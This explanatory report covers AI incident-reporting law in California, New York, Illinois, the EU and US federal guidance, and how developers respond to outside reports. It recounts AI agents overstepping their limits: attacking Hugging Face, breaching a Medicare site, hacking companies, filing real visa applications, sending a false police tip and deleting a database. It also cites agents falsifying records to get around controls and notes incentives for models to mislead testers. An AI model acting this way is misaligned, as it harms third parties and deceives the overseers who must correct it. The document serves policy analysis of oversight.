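If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

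Mandatory reports can be very short. California's form must cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. By comparison, the AI Incident Database's form has seven required fields.

The state penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. New York and Illinois can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must still report, but California's SB 53 sets no penalty if it doesn't.

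### The postponement of Article 73

Article 73 could eventually bring in the widest range of reports, because it covers fairly ordinary systems. It also protects evidence, since after a serious incident a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

None of this applies yet, because in July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments' timetable does not mention Article 73, but the postponed rules include the ones that define a high-risk system. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says the reporting duty will start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

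The Act will generally apply to a high-risk system already on the market on those dates only if its design later changes significantly. A company that started selling a recruiting tool in 2026 and left it largely unchanged might therefore never have to report that the tool discriminates. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

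California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. The reason seems to be that there were no known deaths or injuries, which rules out two of the four categories in the state's definition, and that no public account puts the damage near $1 billion.

The deception category is the closest fit because it does not require anyone to be hurt. METR and Redwood Research found that some of the agents had falsified records. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, because the agents were taking a test of hacking skill. But the state would also have to establish that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. SB 53 does not explain how to measure such an increase or expressly let the Office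 of Emergency Services demand a developer's logs.

This gap may last. California must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the definition of a critical safety incident is not among them. The required review covers only which models and developers the law applies to.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission has said the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

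It could be difficult to impose a fine after the investigation. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, delayed the power to fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack.

### How four other failures came to light

One of OpenAI's agents breached a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

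Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment nearly two months later.

Anthropic revealed in October that a model had applied for US visas. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. According to Hoefer, it filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, but the public learned of the first applications about five months after the model filed them.

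Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip.

A 72-hour legal deadline would have required OpenAI to contact the Australian government weeks earlier, if the law had covered the breach. All three state laws let a developer correct its first report later, so an unfinished investigation is not a good reason to wait. But the same deadline would have saved little time in Philadelphia, because the 72 hours start only when the developer learns of the incident. Most of the delay came before that, while the police had the tip but apparently did not know that an AI model had sent it.

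In the Gemini case, a report to a state government would not have informed the public, because all three states exempt incident reports from public records requests.

### Federal steps in autumn 2026

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in late September that committed them to four layers of controls and audits. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers they must report incidents with their models immediately and quickly repair any damage. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

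It is unclear whether "must" is legally binding here, because no federal law clearly requires companies to report when an agent escapes its limits. The day after the meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for training and evaluating advanced AI agents. These practices include channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

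The guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

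A control incident is one the AI system causes, while a cybersecurity incident is one that targets a computer system or information. The Hugging Face attack was probably both. If an attacker directs the agent's actions, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, the guidance does not treat the result as mainly a control incident.

This definition fits the failures of 2026 much better than those in the state laws do. In the table below, "probably" marks a judgement based on the wording of the definitions.

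| Failure | Critical safety incident (states) | Serious incident (EU, Article 55) | Control incident (federal, voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | No, according to California | Disputed | Probably |
| Medicare statistics breach | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |
| Gemini's intrusions | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |
| Visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
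| False police tip | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Lemos's deleted database | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

The agent that deleted Bruno Lemos's database was working for a customer, so guidance about training and evaluation doesn't cover the deletion. The agent also had access to the live database through a wrong address, rather than by breaking through a control. Many failures ordinary users suffer are similar.

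The guidance asks developers to do more than notify the government. According to Hoefer, it also asks them to keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyze root causes and strengthen controls before the system resumes work. A developer that did all of this would have much better records for an investigator, but it could decline to show them to anyone.

State law could make some federal guidance binding. Each of the three states can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules if the federal document is at least as strict on incident reporting. If a state did so, a developer that chose to follow the federal document but failed to meet it would violate state law. It is unclear whether the October guidance is strict enough to qualify. California could also receive less information under this option,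 because the federal document would not have to require a report to the state. New York would still require a copy.

H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026, would create a path to federal incident reporting. McGregor says it would define the full range of relevant terms, from vulnerabilities and hazards to accidents and misuse, and begin with voluntary measures. The bill has not become law, and if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

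### Two proposals for broader reporting

GovAI argues that the present laws do not reliably ensure that developers report serious incidents or that anyone learns from them. Its September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
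4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbors that encourage candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they make the changes, and share the lessons across the industry.

The October guidance covers parts of the first, second and fifth recommendations, but only as voluntary practices. The third would fill a gap in the EU's rules, which do not require an outside investigation even after a developer reports an incident. The fourth would have made it easier to identify whose agents took over parts of the German wiki.

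Broader reporting would also require more staff to read the reports. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If every developer had to report near misses, a state office might receive hundreds of reports a year and would have to work out which ones mattered.

Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, want reporting to cover more than the largest models. They argue that computing power is a poor guide to the risk from an AI agent, which depends more on how independently it acts, where people use it and what tools it can control. A small model that can change hospital records may be more dangerous than a large one that only drafts emails.

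By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Matias and Zhang note that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and that most of those could do things such as browse the web or control a computer. Matias and Zhang want the businesses that deploy such agents to report failures too, because the developer of an open-weight model may never see them.

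There is still a reasonable case for using computing power as the threshold. A company can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's tools and how independently it acts may change whenever a customer connects it to something new. California's legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, though they acknowledged in SB 53 that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. These are good reasons to limit a legal duty that carries penalties, but weaker reasons to leave everyone else without a place to report.

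Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose shared infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and strong rules for disclosing and reducing conflicts of interest. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful results, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists lack reliable ways to prevent this. Both governments and independent collectors would face this problem.

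### What governments can do that collectors cannot

A developer can ignore a collector's email, but ignoring a government is a legal risk. After OpenAI reported on the Hugging Face attack, the AI Office could reject the company's account as insufficient and start an investigation, but METR could examine only what OpenAI had agreed to show it.

The EU's 2026 amendments give the AI Office stronger powers over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as chatbots and coding agents. The office can inspect a company's premises, order it to explain a system and provide access to it, and require it to keep data. It can also appoint outside experts to help. If a company resists, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is up to about €1.4 million a day, which is more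 than California's maximum penalty for a violation.

New York will also charge large developers a share of the cost of running its new office. A developer that dislikes the office's work still has to pay, unlike a sponsor of the AI Incident Database.

Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. The developer pays the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can read unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. These audits examine whether a developer follows its safety rules, including its procedures for responding to incidents, so they may reveal that a company has no reliable way to notice failures.

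Confidentiality is another advantage, since a company may describe an unfixed weakness more openly if rivals and attackers cannot read the report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the European Commission's reporting template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The American protection is incomplete, because an injured person's lawyer can still seek in court a report that is exempt from public records requests, and SB 53 doesn't promise that the state will not use a report against the company that filed it.

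Illinois may have the most trouble getting candid reports, because developers must report to the attorney general, who can also sue them for penalties. American pilots were unwilling to report their mistakes to the FAA in 1975 for much the same reason. Even when reporting is mandatory, a company that fears a lawsuit can describe an incident as briefly as the law allows, or decide that the law does not require a report.

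### What is left to collectors

Most failures in the public catalogues will never reach these government offices. The state laws do not cover deepfake fraud, invented court citations, lost files or a medical note with a false claim of drug use, unless the case meets one of the four narrow definitions. The EU will receive reports on some discriminatory systems, but not before December 2027. Until then, people who suspect a recruiting tool treated them unfairly will need to report it elsewhere.

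Collectors can also find incidents that a developer has missed and so cannot report. This is the best argument for keeping independent collectors even if governments broaden their laws. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face attack became known, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that no one had discovered or disclosed. Publicity about one failure can therefore prompt companies to search their own logs, while a confidential report to one state may not.

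The state laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but officials must review only the reports from developers and "may" review the others. A user would also have to explain why the event meets a definition that depends on the developer's internal controls or the risk of a catastrophe. An independent collector can accept the user's account first, work out what kind of failure it was later, and pass the report to the state if the failure is serious enough.

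Someone also needs to connect reports about the same product. A developer might file one incident in California, another in New York and a third in Brussels. The states may share reports with other authorities, but the yearly summaries will be anonymous, so readers may not be able to tell whether two incidents involved the same model. A public catalogue can name the model and link the cases, as the AI Incident Database did for cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted files and databases.

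Public records can also be used to check the official figures. California's first summary is due in January 2027. If it includes no critical safety incidents for 2026, legislators will need other sources, such as public records, to learn about Hugging Face, the Medicare website or the false police tip.

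## Do developers change anything because of outside reports?

Developers sometimes fix a particular fault within days of an outside report. Cases where a developer changed its general practice because of one are much harder to find, and most recorded incidents have no public reply on file. Even when a change follows a report, the report may have had less influence than a lawsuit, a regulator or a newspaper.

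### Five possible effects

An outside report can have any of these effects:

- **A reply.** The developer acknowledges the problem, as OpenAI did three days after Bruno Lemos lost a database.
- **A fix.** The developer corrects the fault in that product.
- **A lasting change of practice.** The developer changes how it builds, tests or sells its products, which makes similar faults less likely in later ones.
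- **A change in law or standards.** This can affect companies that never saw the report, as the TREAD Act did after the Firestone recall.
- **No effect.** The vendor of MS-Agent, for example, gave CERT/CC neither a patch nor a statement.

Developers may reply to a report without fixing the problem, since a reply takes little effort. If they fix the problem without replying, outsiders can easily conclude that the report had no effect.

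### How to tell whether a report made the difference

The order of events rules out some claims of influence, because a record finished after the developer responded can't have prompted the response.

A change that follows a report may not have been caused by it, because developers update their products often. Suppose a developer updates a chatbot at random times, once a month on average. The chance of at least one update in the week after a report is 1 − e^(−7/30), or about 21%. If the developer updates it weekly on average, the chance is about 63%.

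An update that follows a report is better evidence of the report's influence if it changes exactly what the report described, especially if nobody else had described it. The developer's own explanation also helps, though a company may prefer to credit its internal checks or avoid suggesting that a lawsuit worked. Comparing the developer with similar companies that the report did not name is even more informative, but few studies do this.

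A common alternative explanation for a change made after a report is that the work had already begun. In NASA's figures on aviation safety alerts, about a third of the recipients who described any action had begun it before the alert arrived. AI developers also test their own products, so they will sometimes already be working on a fault when an outsider reports it.

Press coverage can be a rival explanation for a developer's change or the way a report led to it. A collector deserves some credit for what the coverage achieved if journalists learned of the fault from the collector, but none if they found it themselves and the collector filed their articles afterwards. Lawsuits raise the same issue, because lawyers may rely on testimony that a collector gathered or find their clients independently.

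### What companies said after 962 incidents

Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports that contain a public response from a company responsible for the AI system. By March 2025, according to Richards and colleagues, they had tagged 163 of the 4,743 reports, covering 48 of the 962 incidents. But only five of the 163 met the database's definition of an official response. The others quoted a company answering a journalist or regulator, or recorded what victims, parents and lawmakers had said. No developer or deployer appears to have submitted a response itself.

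One of the official responses was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch. Another came from a company whose security robot had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. In a third, Google acknowledged that Gemini had produced inaccurate historical images. The companies said they intended to improve but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

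The indirect replies often blamed someone else. When a sepsis prediction tool made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

Organisations seemed to get more substantial responses than individual users did. Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month after one of its products harmed an organisation, but it responded to the people its chatbot Tay insulted with a blog post. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They also looked at seven incidents that drew responses, in each of which a company had harmed users of a system it had built and deployed itself. Authorities held the company to account in three, in some cases under existing trade or data law. In most of the others, the company only issued a statement or temporarily switched off a feature.

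One might expect more responses when everyone knows which company is responsible, but the tags don't show this:

| Who was responsible | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with tagged responses |
|---|---|---|
| One known organisation, as developer and deployer | 45% | 33% |
| Developer and deployer both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

Richards and colleagues suggest that some companies are powerful enough to ignore embarrassing publicity unless a regulator gets involved. When nobody knows who is responsible, victims have no one to complain to, so they may demand new laws instead. In 2023, for example, AI-made nude images of students reportedly circulated at a New Jersey high school. One of the students, aged 14, campaigned in Washington with her mother. The state promised to draft a law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill.

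These percentages suggest that knowing who was responsible did not reliably produce a response. They do not show that identifying a company makes it less likely to respond. When the developer was unknown, any response must have come from someone else, and the gap between 45% and 33% is only about six of the 48 incidents. The editors may also have missed some responses, since a company could have compensated a victim privately or fixed the fault without telling anyone.

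### What companies told their investors

Companies listed on US stock markets must disclose important risks and events to investors in regulatory filings, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Senior staff and lawyers have therefore probably considered any incident that appears in these filings.

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, October 2026) looked for such cases in company filings. The researchers started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three-quarters of the matches. For each matched incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

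| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal or regulatory matter | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Of the 278 general warnings, 84 matched both the technology and the harm, and the rest were only loosely relevant. To check their search, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the bottom two rows and found no specific disclosure they had missed. The second row is less reliable because a second coder classified all three of its incidents differently.

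The incidents that did appear mostly involved large losses or legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that had used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors led to a disclosure in the top two rows.

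This does not show that the companies broke the law or ignored the incidents. They need to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one chatbot error rarely matters to the finances of a company as large as Alphabet. A company can also fix a fault without mentioning it to investors. The researchers did not search press releases, company blogs or earnings calls, and they left out private companies. They also did not test whether companies had added the general warnings after the incidents.

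Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, made that before-and-after comparison. They took 1,901 incidents from the three large public catalogues and used language models to classify both the incidents and the risks in company filings, with human checks on samples. In 1,049 cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand. In only 99 of those cases (9%) did the company disclose it by its next regular filing.

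Some of those 99 disclosures may have had little to do with the incidents. Nearly two-thirds of the incidents began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were expanding the range of AI risks they disclosed. Warnings about many kinds of AI risk increased together after ChatGPT's release, which suggests a shared cause.

Companies that had already disclosed the risk usually left the wording alone or changed it only in general terms. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its warnings without acknowledging that the risk had materialised. The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

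Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, but for only 2% of incidents that harmed society more broadly, such as through disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because harm to the public rarely gives any one person a claim against the company. They cannot confirm this because they could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them.

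Allmendinger and colleagues also describe some incidents that led to action, which they attribute to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Facebook stopped using face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved Meta's $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI.

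### An audit that named three companies

Unlike most case histories, an older study of face-analysis software includes a group of companies that the critics had not named. In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested how accurately commercial software identified people's gender from photographs. It named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, and reported that their products made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other groups.

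*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products in August 2018 on the same photographs, along with products from Amazon and Kairos that the first audit had not covered. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

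The two companies that the audit had not named did much worse on darker-skinned women. Amazon's product got 31.4% of them wrong and Kairos's got 22.5% wrong, compared with overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6%.

The result is good evidence that the audit influenced the companies, because the largest improvement was for the group it had highlighted. However, Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon or Kairos, so they could show that those products were behind in August 2018 but not how much the products had improved. Five companies are also a small sample, and they were not randomly assigned to be named or left out. Since naming a company tends to attract press coverage, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the audit from the effect of the coverage.

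Later audits partly support the finding. *Saving Face* (2020) tested Amazon and Microsoft, which had both released new versions in response to public audits of their gender classification, and Clarifai, which no audit had publicly tested on that task. Clarifai had notably larger gaps between groups. Amazon's case is especially useful because it was one of the unnamed companies in the 2018 comparison and released a new version after Raji and Buolamwini named it.

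The improvements may have been narrow. Amazon's system did only slightly better than chance at estimating age, which the earlier audits had not tested. This shows that a better score on one task is weak evidence of good performance on others. It doesn't prove that Amazon worked only on what auditors had measured, since age has more possible answers than gender.

*Two-Face* (2021) reviewed several follow-up audits and found that disparities persisted after the first audit. It counts IBM's decision to stop developing facial recognition as a positive result of this research. IBM announced the decision in June 2020, during nationwide protests over policing, so the audits were probably only part of the reason.

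### A teddy bear on OpenAI's models

One of the clearest recent cases began with a consumer group's tests of toys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, written for the US PIRG Education Fund, reported that AI toys could have disturbing conversations (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The worst was Kumma, a plush bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. It gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes (Combs, 2025).

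The main events took place over about four months:

- **November 2025:** PIRG published its report. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access a day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.
- **14 November:** PIRG announced the suspension, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit.
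- **Later in November:** FoloToy resumed sales, and Futurism found that customers could again choose OpenAI models for the bear.
- **December:** PIRG published a new report on AI toys and said that Kumma no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual kinks.
- **March 2026:** PIRG published a further report, on the wider use of adult chatbots in toys.

PIRG's influence is easy to establish here because it ran the tests itself and FoloToy said it paused sales after learning of the findings. OpenAI acted within a day and told OPB that FoloToy had violated its policies (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). PIRG then retested and confirmed that the two faults it had highlighted were gone.

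OpenAI could also act quickly because FoloToy depended on its models. It could suspend FoloToy's access without changing a model, then restore it once FoloToy had made changes. This would be less useful for a fault in ChatGPT itself, since OpenAI would have to restrict its own product.

PIRG's broader warning seems to have had much less effect. When OpenAI suspended FoloToy, PIRG's R.J. Cross called the removal of one product "far from a systemic fix", according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. In March 2026, PIRG found more than 20 toys that ran on ChatGPT, although OpenAI said in its policies that its systems were unsuitable for children. Da Costa reports in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that major AI companies asked toy developers only for an email address and a credit card, and that PIRG's researchers could build a chatbot for a teddy bear in 15 minutes.

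A single count cannot show whether the number of such toys had risen or fallen since November. But even if OpenAI or its competitors had tightened their checks on toy makers, PIRG's researchers still got access easily.

The reports did help put the issue on politicians' agenda. Senator Blackburn's office published a letter asking FoloToy about children's data and requesting answers by 25 February 2026. On 12 March, two other senators wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, urging it to investigate AI toys, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children from Risky, Age-Inappropriate AI* (Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, 2026). Neither letter changed the law.

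### Grok's image tool

It is harder to say who deserves credit for the restrictions on Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. A new feature let users edit pictures of real people, and many used it to make women and children appear undressed. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) dates the surge in these images from 29 December 2025.

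By 9 January 2026, researchers had found that Grok was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. That day, xAI limited the image tool to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). The change reduced the number of people who could use the tool but did not in itself stop subscribers from making the same images. On 14 January, X announced further restrictions meant to prevent Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026).

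The best-known figure came on 22 January, after X and xAI had announced restrictions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that X had sued in 2023, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate can't have caused the restrictions, but it may have increased the pressure on the companies to keep them, or helped regulators judge the scale of the harm.

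The OECD's entry could easily mislead a reader about this, because its AI-generated summary gives the 3 million figure and then says that restrictions came "only after widespread harm and public outcry". Although the images came before the restrictions, the estimate did not.

Researchers' earlier counts could have influenced xAI, since they came before the first restriction. But victims and regulators were also protesting, and several countries banned Grok, as SpaceDaily reported. Many of the images were public on X, so journalists and victims could see the problem without a collector's help. The researchers mainly added evidence of the problem's scale, which made it harder to dismiss as a few isolated cases.

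### Delusions and the retirement of GPT-4o

The link between collected testimony and OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o is weaker. The Human Line Project began gathering accounts of chatbot-related delusions in 2025. In late January 2026, news came out that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 30 January the Tech Justice Law Project, a group involved in lawsuits against OpenAI, responded in its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026). The group said that the model had pushed adults to lose touch with reality, and that its lawsuits had revealed that OpenAI knew from the beginning that the model was particularly dangerous.

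The testimony came before the decision, but so did the lawsuits and a lot of press coverage. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to retire GPT-4o because it was already one of the company's older models when it ran in Kumma. The law project's statement is an accusation from one side of a legal dispute and does not show why OpenAI acted when it did. Internal messages about the decision would be much better evidence, and a court might make some of them public.

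Even if collected testimony did not affect the date, it could have affected the lawsuits or the design of later models. Tracing that influence would require a record of who received the accounts and what they did with them.

### Influence through standards, insurers and courts

Collectors can also influence developers that never read their reports, by shaping standards. McGregor says the OECD's reporting framework, which drew on the AI Incident Database's work, led the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and ETSI, a European standards body, to start developing incident standards. McGregor has an interest in the database's reputation, so this is weaker evidence than an account from the standards bodies would be.

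A standard could still affect companies that ignore individual complaints. If it specified what to record after an incident, a hospital buying an AI note-taker could require the supplier to follow it as part of the contract. The supplier would then have to record each incident's date, the system's version and the harm, even if the law didn't require it. But ISO and ETSI standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and a company could keep good records without fixing anything.

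Insurers could have a similar effect by charging more for risky products or refusing to cover them. They would struggle to set prices using the public catalogues, which don't show how often a product fails per use. They could more easily use the records to choose conditions of cover, such as requiring a law firm to check every citation an AI tool produces. There seems to be no well-documented case of a collector's records leading an insurer to change an AI developer's behaviour.

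Courts have more obvious power over developers, and McGregor points to a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI and to a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. In some cases, a plaintiff has to show that a company knew or should have known about a danger. A public record of earlier, similar failures could help prove this, even if the news reports in it are poor evidence of what caused the plaintiff's injury.

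Police in Detroit changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and one successful lawsuit. The case is in the AI Incident Database, though it involves a police force rather than a developer. Richards and colleagues note that the police added safeguards but continued to defend the technology's benefits. The database recorded the change, but the pressure for it came from the people who had been through the arrests and the lawsuit.
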